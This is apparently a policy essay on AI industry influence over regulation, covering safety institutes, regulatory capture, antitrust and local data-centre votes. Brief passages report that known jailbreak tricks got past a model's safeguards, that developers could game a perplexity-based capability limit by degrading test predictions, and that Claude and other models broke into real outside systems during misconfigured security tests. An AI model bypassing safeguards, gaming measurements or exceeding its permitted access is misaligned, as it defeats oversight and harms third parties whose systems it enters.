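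Lists of names aren't enough to separate these effects from ordinary hiring. Ball had opposed SB 1047 before he joined the government, so the prospect of a job at OpenAI is unlikely to explain his views. Driscoll ran a department that buys technology and does not regulate AI developers, so the conflict-of-interest concerns in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) apply more to contracts than to safety rules. Other recruits come from intelligence agencies and help protect the companies from foreign spies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the revolving door was yet a serious problem, though several expected it to become one once there were rules to interpret.

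### Governments that test models themselves

Governments can reduce their dependence by testing models themselves. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. Its senior staff have included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so hiring from industry can also bring expertise into government. In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published results from their tests of an Anthropic model before its release. The American testers found that publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, which an official who had read only a company's description of its safeguards might not have known.

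But the institute relies on companies' cooperation. A developer can decide how early to hand over a model and how much to reveal about it, and testers who publish embarrassing results might worry that the developer won't invite them back.

The American centre is weaker. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and belongs to the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes it as tiny, with no permanent leader, and says it has stopped publishing its research. Its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That threatens its independence from politicians more directly than its independence from companies, although several of the companies have courted this White House. CBS News' *White House framework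 for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how much of the framework follows the companies' preferences.

Even a government tester may use measures that a company designed. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, published DualChem, a benchmark for the risks of using AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the benchmark is meant to help government agencies. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, so a company with a financial tie to a developer is helping to define what counts as a dangerous model. The test may be good, and agencies can check it, but they should not have to rely on it alone. The federal standards agency,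 NIST, launched its own evaluation platform in July. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform grades models with exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Guaranteed access to models would reduce regulators' dependence the most, because even experts can't check a claim about a model they can't examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to take such claims on faith. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it. Companies object that wider access makes theft or leaks more likely. That objection is fair for access to the model's underlying files, but weaker for letting officials question the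 model through a secure connection or see the full list of tests the developer has run.

Access is of little use to regulators without staff who know what to look for. Better-funded public testing bodies would help, and in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would put the American centre into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But governments struggle to match the industry's pay. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, von Knebel warns about the usual substitutes: borrowing staff from companies creates conflicts of interest, and running supervised trials with selected firms may lead to favouritism. Companies have also helped to pay for technical staff in Congress. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely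 to choose the most extreme rules. The experts may have prevented mistakes, or they may have brought the industry's assumptions with them.

Independent funding would help most with questions that companies don't want to pay to answer. Public grants and shared computing power would let academics study large models without a developer's help. Wei and colleagues would extend independent funding to think tanks and auditors, whereas under the White House Accord each company hires its own auditor. Governments and foundations have their own preferences, so several funders would be safer than one.

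Limits on job moves are the hardest to get right. Federal law already stops many senior officials from lobbying their old departments for a year or more, but it generally lets them take a job in the industry and advise their new colleagues. A long ban on taking such jobs would prevent this, but it would also deter the engineers testing bodies most need, since few of them would give up the rest of their careers for two years in government. A narrower rule would require officials to withdraw from decisions about any company with which they are discussing a job, and make those withdrawals public. This would address the clearest conflict of interest and deter far fewer recruits.

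## Do safety rules benefit the large AI companies that ask for them?

Safety rules could benefit large AI companies, but the American AI safety laws passed so far give them little protection from competition. A costly rule helps an established company when it burdens smaller rivals more, but the main duties in California's and New York's laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The licensing system that OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended in 2023 would have been easier to abuse. Some companies that ask for safety rules probably hope to gain from them, but a rule can benefit both its supporters and the public.

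### How a costly rule can pay

Stigler predicted that established firms would ask for regulation that keeps newcomers out. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write a safety plan, test its models and hire an auditor, and complying costs each developer $10 million a year.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | $10 million | 0.05% |
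| Small | $50 million | $10 million | 20% |

The burden is 400 times as heavy for the small developer, and might force it to close. If the small developer would otherwise have taken 1 per cent of the large developer's sales, worth $200 million in revenue and perhaps $50 million in profit, the law leaves the large developer $40 million better off. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

A safety rule gives the large developer this advantage only if the cost is fixed. A charge of 0.05 per cent of revenue would still cost the large developer $10 million, but the small one only $25,000. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the small developer pays nothing and gains a slight advantage.

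A size exemption helps open-weight developers less, and some of them are large. These developers publish the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that they often can't monitor how people use their models, and that users can remove the safeguards with little computing power. A duty to prevent misuse could therefore be impossible for them to meet, however much they spent, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers could comply.

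How much compliance costs matter also depends on what else keeps rivals out. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because training a model is very expensive and running it is cheap. An extra $10 million for compliance will hardly stop a newcomer that already needs $1 billion to train a model. The same cost would matter more to companies behind the frontier, where Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition. They still warn regulators to watch for lobbying meant to deter new firms.

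The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, sees more competition among the leading AI companies. It reports that the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that prices, adjusted for quality, have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Companies under that much pressure have more reason to want protection from rivals. But this only establishes a motive, and the institute doesn't identify an AI rule that has kept a competitor out of the market.

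### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained how a rule that serves a few firms can win wide support. In the 1970s he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government, expecting companies to oppose the expensive ones. Some companies instead feared that he would get rid of those regulations. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) compares this with laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also support them because they close legal competitors for a day.

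The two groups need not meet or like each other. Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that the Baptists supply a public justification and the bootleggers supply money, and that neither is usually enough alone. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to.

A 1977 change to the Clean Air Act required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. Producers of high-sulphur eastern coal did too, because a power company that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner coal from the West. A limit on sulphur emissions would have let each plant choose whichever was cheaper, a scrubber or cleaner coal.

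Yandle recommended reading the details of a rule for signs of who benefits. He was suspicious of rules that prescribe a particular technology, set stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, or exempt whatever already exists. Checking these details is more useful than applying his general "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, which fits almost any law that has both a moral case and a commercial beneficiary. Yandle himself remarked that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere once one knows the theory.

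### The fight over licensing

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. Licensing is the most direct way to control entry to a market, because an official can refuse to grant a licence. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, admitted no new major airline between 1938 and 1978.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed Yandle's terms in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called sincere safety campaigners the Baptists. The bootleggers were the chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source software. That October Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stoking fear of human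 extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Hassabis rejected the accusation.

These critics had commercial interests too. Andreessen and Ng invested in AI start-ups, and LeCun's employer was giving away its models to compete with companies that sold theirs. Their interests don't make them wrong, just as Altman's don't make him wrong. A badly designed licensing body could have done what they feared.

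Later events fit poorly with the theory that large AI companies want safety rules to keep out competitors. Altman had asked for a threshold that would spare smaller companies. At the same hearing, IBM's representative opposed a licensing agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. When California's SB 1047 proposed safety duties only for models that cost more than $100 million to train, OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought it. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* stresses how hard much of the industry resisted the bill despite its narrow scope. A company that wanted protection from competitors would have had reason to welcome it. It seems more likely that OpenAI liked the general idea of regulation, which it could praise without committing to anything, and disliked this particular bill.

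Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, argues that a fixed threshold based on a model's characteristics will gradually catch smaller firms. Suppose a law covers any model trained with more than a set number of computing operations, and that reaching this number costs $40 million today. If the price of computing halves every two years, it will cost $10 million in four years, and companies the law wasn't meant to cover will have to comply. Ball would regulate companies instead of models, which SB 53's revenue threshold partly does. *Law Proofing the Future* favours relying on general laws, such as those against fraud and negligence, instead of any AI-specific ones. General laws don't impose a compliance programme on every newcomer, but they mostly act after someone has been hurt, so they are poorly suited to catastrophic risks.

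### The case against Anthropic

Anthropic has attracted the most suspicion since 2025 because it supports specific bills and pays for political campaigns. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused it of running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering, and blamed it for state rules that he said were hurting start-ups. A month later LeCun accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First's network made such accusations easier to believe.

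Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The first point is strong. The second is weaker because it applies to start-ups that build apps on Claude, but not to those that train rival models.

Anthropic could still gain in other ways. It had already published the kind of safety framework that SB 53 requires, so the law cost it little. If Anthropic spends more than its rivals on safety, a law that forces them to match it removes a competitive disadvantage. Such a law raises rivals' costs, but the extra spending pays for something the public wants. The same is true when a factory that already filters its smoke supports a clean air law.

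*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* gives another reason not to treat a company's gain from a rule as proof that the public loses. In its theoretical model, one company develops an AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Rules that place suitable safety duties on both companies can leave both better off. Weak rules aimed mainly at the second company can lead to less investment in safety than no rules at all. A developer that lobbies to move its duties onto its customers therefore deserves more suspicion than one that accepts duties of its own.

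### Too many rules or too few?

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues for caution about safety regulation because it has enormous potential for capture, which Metcalf defines as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. Metcalf also examines the harms that captured safety rules could do, including to smaller developers. This warning about what could happen is a good reason to look closely at how lawmakers write a safety rule, but a much weaker reason to have no rule. Metcalf's definition also fits rules that shut out rivals better than it fits the quiet weakening of rules, which most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues considered the more likely danger.

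Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety work to steer governments away from binding law. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have described the science of testing AI for dangerous abilities as "nascent". In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic gave this as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too soon. Yet the companies use the same tests in their voluntary safety policies to decide when a model needs stronger precautions. Yew and Judge see a loop in which companies treat the tests as rigorous enough to justify self-regulation but too immature to justify law. The companies then fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific without making it compulsory.

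Companies may have an innocent reason to prefer voluntary tests, because they can revise one in a week, while a legislature may take years to replace a bad test written into law. But that delay is also a reason to let an expert agency set and update the tests, and Anthropic had asked California in its letter not to create such an agency.

Like the companies accused of wanting too much regulation, companies that ask for open-source exemptions can hold principles that match their business plans. In 2021, Google told the European Commission that its AI Act should leave out open-source software because of its importance to innovation, and the final Act exempts many open-source systems. In California, the AI Alliance, to which Meta belongs, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. These exceptions protect small developers and universities, but they are also very valuable to a very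 large company that can call its models open.

Yew and Judge's evidence shows that companies use these arguments and, in the European case, that the law changed in the direction one of them had requested. It doesn't show that lawmakers would otherwise have passed stricter rules. Yew and Judge also don't claim that the safety techniques are ineffective or the companies insincere.

### When oil companies asked for a carbon price

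Energy firms faced the same suspicion when they backed carbon pricing. Yandle thought some expected to profit. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for rich countries, would have hurt coal most and helped natural gas. Shell was promoting gas in coal-burning countries such as India and China. Enron, an energy company with a renewables division, endorsed President Clinton's climate plan, which included $3.6 billion in tax credits.

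Grumbach suspected that companies backed cap and trade only as a hedge, and the logic is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a strict law would cost a company $4 billion and a mild one $1 billion. If M is the cost of the mild law, S the cost of the strict one, and q the chance that the strict law passes when the company does nothing, then the company gains by accepting the mild law whenever

q > M / S

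Here M/S is 1/4. If the strict law has a 50 per cent chance of passing, the company expects to lose $2 billion and should welcome the mild law. If the chance drops to 10 per cent, the expected loss is $400 million and the company should go back to opposing both. That would explain why the US Climate Action Partnership's members lost interest once the threat had faded. A company that expected to profit from the law, as a gas producer might, would have had reason to keep supporting it.

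Later events support the hedging explanation for at least some oil companies. In 2017 ExxonMobil, BP and Shell backed a proposed carbon tax whose original version would also have ended federal regulation of carbon emissions and shielded companies from climate lawsuits. The next year, BP spent about $13 million to help defeat a carbon fee on the ballot in Washington State, arguing that it was badly designed and exempted some large polluters. In 2021 Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, secretly filmed an ExxonMobil lobbyist saying that a carbon tax was not going to happen and that supporting one gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil said his comments did not represent its position.

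AI companies have a similar reason to hedge. A mild federal law that overrides state laws would protect them from strict laws in as many as fifty states, so Grumbach would expect OpenAI to support a consistent federal framework, as it does, whether or not it worries about safety.

### The slowdown lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs claim the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, making the subscriptions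 worth less. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several companies acknowledged intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. In 1961 the US Supreme Court ruled that railways had not broken antitrust law by campaigning together for laws that hurt truckers. Companies may therefore lobby jointly for a rule that damages their rivals, but may not privately agree to restrain competition. The lawsuit depends on whether four public statements amounted to an agreement. It can't settle whether AI companies want regulation as a barrier to entry, because asking for such regulation would be legal even if they do.

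A joint slowdown could still be self-serving. If four leading companies each spend billions of dollars a year trying to overtake one another, all four could save money by slowing down together, much as cartel members gain by restricting output together. But a slowdown that binds only the leaders would let other companies catch up. To protect their lead, the four would need the government to slow those companies too.

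Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for something much broader. Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who wants strict AI rules, refused to consider giving such powerful companies permission to collude. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

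The two requests are compatible, since a company that fears a race might want either a law or a truce to end it. But it may not need an antitrust exemption to cooperate with its rivals on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing antitrust law already allows such cooperation or regulators need to give clearer guidance. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law already leaves several routes for joint safety work. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse. That charge would be much stronger against a company that turned down a narrow, supervised permission and held out for a broad one.

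### A limit on capability

Developers who wanted to end a race could also agree on a limit to how capable their models may become, which nobody could pass without adequate safeguards. Such a limit needs a yardstick, and the choice would help some companies more than others. One possible yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the N words (or fragments of words) that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p<sub>N</sub>, then

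perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, while a better model that gave each a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number and tends to improve steadily as developers build larger models.

But a developer could game a perplexity limit, for example by worsening a model's predictions on the test text without making it worse at writing software. The limit might also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. This training can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

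Any single measure favours companies that are good at whatever it leaves out. One that leaves out reinforcement learning would favour companies that get the most from that technique, and a limit on computing power would favour those with the most efficient methods.

The limit would not obviously hurt small developers, who are far below it. Yandle's advice about details applies once they reach it. If the leaders' existing models were exempt, or if the leaders decided what counts as an adequate safeguard, later developers would have to meet requirements that the leaders had avoided or written. A private agreement on limits would also risk another lawsuit like September's, unless a government made the limits law.

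### How to tell sincere support from self-serving support

General statements in favour of regulation are almost no evidence that a company is sincere, because a cynical company would make them too. Support for a specific rule that would cost the company more than its rivals is much better evidence. If a sincere company is three times as likely as a cynical one to back such a rule, seeing a company back it raises the odds that it is sincere from even to three to one. SB 53 cost Anthropic too little for the company's support to be strong evidence. Support for compulsory audits, with published results and an auditor the company does not choose, would be stronger.

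Judging by the oil companies' record, one test of a company's motives is whether it still asks for regulation when the threat of stricter rules recedes. Anthropic kept asking after Trump took office and federal rules became unlikely, even though the White House attacked it for doing so. This suggests its support was more than a hedge against stricter rules, but the evidence is limited because states were still writing laws.

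A company's drafting requests can also reveal whether it is worried about safety. If it is, it should accept exemptions for small developers who pose little risk and not ask for special treatment for models already on sale. Internal documents would be even better evidence. The best evidence against Exxon came from its own files, and a memo listing the competitors that a safety rule would eliminate would be similarly damaging to an AI company.

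Share prices can help show which companies benefit from a safety rule, whatever its supporters intended. Meng and Rode's method would compare changes in a bill's chances of passing with changes in the share prices of its supporters and opponents. If a safety bill became more likely to pass and its corporate backers' shares rose while smaller rivals' shares fell, that would suggest investors expected the bill to act as a barrier to competition. Researchers could also check whether fewer new developers appear in places that pass such laws, but so few companies train frontier models that a clear answer may take years.

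## When do dispersed opponents defeat a concentrated industry?

Dispersed opponents tend to win when they don't have to organise a large group. Sometimes a project hurts one town so badly that its residents, like a small industry, have enough at stake to organise. At other times a disaster gets everyone's attention, or a politician, a rich donor or a few plaintiffs act on the public's behalf. Opponents of AI data centres won almost every local vote on the projects in 2026. The public has had much less success in influencing how companies develop their models, although most Americans want stricter rules.

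### When one town bears the cost

In the earlier example, a campaign was worth only $2 to each member of the public. Suppose instead that a data centre would cost each of 200 nearby households $15,000 in noise and lower house prices. A petition drive that makes the project 20 percentage points less likely is worth $3,000 to each household. If the drive costs $10,000 in time and printing, four households could pay for it and still come out ahead. Households can also see which neighbours haven't helped.

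On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against development in 40, according to Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Effect of the vote | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Banned some data centres, often only large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Paused development for six months | 3 | Maine |
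| Introduced zoning | 2 | Ohio |
| Required voters' approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
| Rejected a rezoning, a new land use or a deal with a developer | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Gave officials non-binding advice against data centres | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |

Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, used a longer list of 47 measures for the same day and found that the restricting side won 46 of them, with a median of about 77 per cent of the vote. The one exception on both lists was Harwood, North Dakota, which voted 325 to 105 against requiring independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. That vote is weak evidence of support for data centres. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the rule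 would not have affected the data centre already being built there, and Lundry found that procedural rules did much worse everywhere than direct questions about data centres.

Ohio shows how much the size of the group matters. Residents there won 21 local votes, but a proposed state constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts never reached the ballot. It needed 413,487 signatures, and its backers missed the July deadline (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a vote. Montminy also notes that citizens' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 local measures Ballotpedia had counted by September.

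Public opinion was not the obstacle to a statewide campaign. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48 per cent of them strongly, while 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant. Half of the data centres' opponents mentioned the centres' use of resources such as water and energy, and far fewer mentioned AI itself. These worries have brought conservative farmers and ranchers together with left-leaning environmental groups, as Levy (2026) describes in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections*.

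Counting victories overstates what opponents achieved. Nine were only advisory. In Wilmington, Ohio, where voters overturned four rezonings, the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Local opponents do best before construction starts. Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the nation's first anti-data-centre referendum in April, which restricted future projects, but the city already had a large one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*).

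Officials who back data centres have more reason to fear losing office. In Piqua, Ohio, voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's planned $1 billion data centre, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats swept Texas*. Most councillors elsewhere have probably noticed the result.

### What happened to local bans on drilling

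Opponents of fossil fuel companies have also used local bans, with mixed results. In November 2014, voters in Denton, a Texas city on a large gas field, banned fracking, a method of extracting gas by breaking up rock with high-pressure fluid. Within six months, the state legislature passed a law that stopped cities from banning it. Colorado's supreme court struck down a similar ban in Longmont in 2016. But New York's highest court upheld bans by two small towns in 2014, and the governor announced a statewide ban later that year. The local campaigns were much alike, and state governments decided which bans lasted.

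Pipeline opponents have often won by causing delay. Lawsuits held up the Atlantic Coast Pipeline, which was to carry gas to Virginia and North Carolina, until its expected cost rose from about $5 billion to $8 billion. Its developers cancelled it in 2020. The nearby Mountain Valley Pipeline also ran years late, but in 2023 Congress ordered federal agencies to approve it, and it opened the next year.

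Presidents have mattered just as much. Barack Obama rejected the Keystone XL oil pipeline, Donald Trump revived it, and Joe Biden revoked its permit in 2021, after which its developer abandoned the project. Protests at Standing Rock, North Dakota, paused construction of the Dakota Access Pipeline in 2016, but Trump lifted the pause, and oil has flowed since 2017. In 2025 a jury ordered Greenpeace to pay the pipeline's owner, Energy Transfer, more than $660 million over the protests. A judge later cut this to about $345 million, which is still enough to deter other groups.

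Even the successful campaigns did little to reduce drilling, and American oil production has since reached record levels. Local defeats will probably hurt AI companies even less. A pipeline has to cross particular land, so one refusal can stop the whole project, but a data centre can usually be built in another county.

A state government could also override its towns, as Texas did in Denton. That looks less likely in some states after the 2026 elections. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium on data centres, and the governor she defeated had already told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. If all those states acted, companies would have much more trouble finding another site.

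### Shocks

Oil spills have changed policy because voters could see the damage. After a well off Santa Barbara blew out in 1969 and covered California beaches in oil, the state stopped granting new oil leases in its own waters, and Congress passed a law requiring environmental reviews of major federal projects. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the federal government abolished the Minerals Management Service, but Congress passed no major new law on drilling safety.

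AI companies also had accidents in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

Polls taken afterwards show that the public was worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make sure it stayed under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast, a new AP-NORC poll finds*). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73 per cent were concerned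 that AI might threaten human survival.

It is harder to say how much the break-ins contributed. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation in October, including 61 per cent of Republicans. That was only six points more than in December 2025, and other things had also happened in between. Company leaders responded by calling for a slowdown and signing the voluntary White House Accord, but Congress passed no safety law. The break-ins killed nobody and, unlike an oil spill on a beach, left no visible damage to photograph.

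People can also want a rule without voting on it. Lundry describes an October survey, conducted by TrueDot.ai and paid for by OpenAI, that asked about data centres in two ways. When it asked people how much candidates' positions had influenced their vote, 57 per cent answered "a lot" or "some". It asked a separate group first whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 per cent said they had. Just 3 per cent called data centres the most important issue. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the difference in wording would have produced the gap between the two groups whoever paid. In Culpepper's terms, data centres were still much less salient than the cost of living.

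### Politicians who take up the cause

Data centres have attracted many of the political entrepreneurs Wilson described. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium (Marx, 2026, *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*). Campaigns featured data centres in hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of television advertisements (ABC News, 2026, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*). In Georgia, where electricity bills became a central issue, Democrats won control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996 (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

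So far this has produced more promises than laws. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on large data centres, but the governor vetoed it, and many other state bills had not advanced past introduction by June (Rockefeller Institute, *Updates on the Cloud*, 2026). The next governors of Maine, Georgia and Texas have all called for pauses, so 2027 will be a better test of whether the promises become law.

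Some politicians have also championed rules for AI models. Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York both got laws passed, though in weakened form. But a politician who opposes a data centre can promise voters lower electricity bills, while one who wants models tested can only promise to prevent harm.

Jay Inslee, Washington's governor, built much of his career on climate and ran for president on it. In 2021 he signed a law that caps the state's emissions and makes companies pay for permits. A wealthy investor funded a campaign to repeal it, and in 2024 about 62 per cent of voters chose to keep it. But BP had supported the law, so the public was not facing a united industry.

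### Who pays for the organising?

The political scientist Jack Walker's survey of interest groups, *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), found that most citizen groups had begun with money from outside patrons such as foundations and rich individuals. Patrons who cover the costs for everyone else also get to choose which cause a group takes up.

Between 2007 and 2010, people connected to Chesapeake Energy, a gas company that stood to gain from coal's decline, gave the Sierra Club about $26 million for its campaign against American coal plants. The club later refused more of the money, and its new leader disclosed the gifts in 2012. In 2011 Michael Bloomberg, who had no obvious financial stake in the outcome, pledged $50 million to the campaign. Coal's share of American electricity then fell from 42 per cent to about 16 per cent by 2023, although cheap natural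 gas was probably the main reason. The campaign may have served the public equally well with either donor's money, but nobody would have expected Chesapeake to fund a campaign against fracking.

Donors to AI safety groups are similarly mixed. Anthropic, Public First's most important backer, is a concentrated interest even if its concern is sincere, because the rules it supports will also bind its competitors. The employees who pooled money for the Guardrails Alliance also have stakes in the industry, but they gave against what looked like their employer's interest. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research and advocacy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who was also an early investor in Anthropic. He has reportedly moved his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle.

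A donor who gains nothing from a rule is not a concentrated interest in Olson's sense. But such donors don't represent the public either, since nobody elected them and they fund work on their own concerns. They agree with most Americans on human control of AI. However, the public cares about protecting workers roughly as much, and safety donors have put much less money into that. Politicians may mistake the donors' priorities for the voters'.

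### Cases that need few plaintiffs

One person with a good case can get a court to impose costs on a whole industry. The Dutch group Urgenda and 886 citizens sued their government over its climate policy, and in 2019 the country's supreme court ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The Netherlands narrowly met the target, partly because of the pandemic. In Montana, 16 young people got a court to strike down a law that had stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing projects.

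Suits against the companies themselves have been less successful. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, but an appeal court cancelled the order in 2024. New York's attorney general lost a case in 2019 that accused ExxonMobil of misleading investors about the costs of climate rules. Dozens of American states, cities and counties have sued oil companies over climate damage or deception. None had won damages for climate harm by early 2026, when the US Supreme Court agreed to consider whether federal law blocks a case brought by Boulder, Colorado.

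Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. A judge ruled that training a model on books was lawful but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The case changed how a developer may acquire its data but left it free to train on books it has bought.

State attorneys general have an extra advantage because taxpayers already fund their lawyers. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, alleging that it endangered children. The company had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots after families sued it over the deaths of young users. It went bankrupt in October. When it tried to sell its users' chats, 42 attorneys general objected, TechSpot reported in November. The company now says the buyer won't receive under-18s' accounts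 or data.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware went further without a trial. OpenAI needed their approval to become a more conventional company because a charity controlled it. In October 2025 they agreed on conditions, one of which lets the non-profit parent's safety committee halt the release of a model. The committee's members come from OpenAI's board, so its independence is doubtful. Still, few other US public bodies have obtained any power over a model's release. The attorneys general did so using old charity laws that no AI company had thought to lobby against.

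### Do data centres distract from the companies' power?

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who write about technology and democracy, argue in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) that opponents of AI are concentrating on too small a target. They say companies can do without many of their proposed sites and will fight for the ones they need. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has 3,000 people, rejected a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued, and the township settled and let the project go ahead. Meanwhile, the companies are trying to take over the value that whole industries create, and are spending heavily on politics to protect that effort. Schneier and Sanders would rather see campaigns for state regulation of AI, taxes on computing and public financing of elections. They also dismiss both AI camps' talk of safety as mostly marketing.

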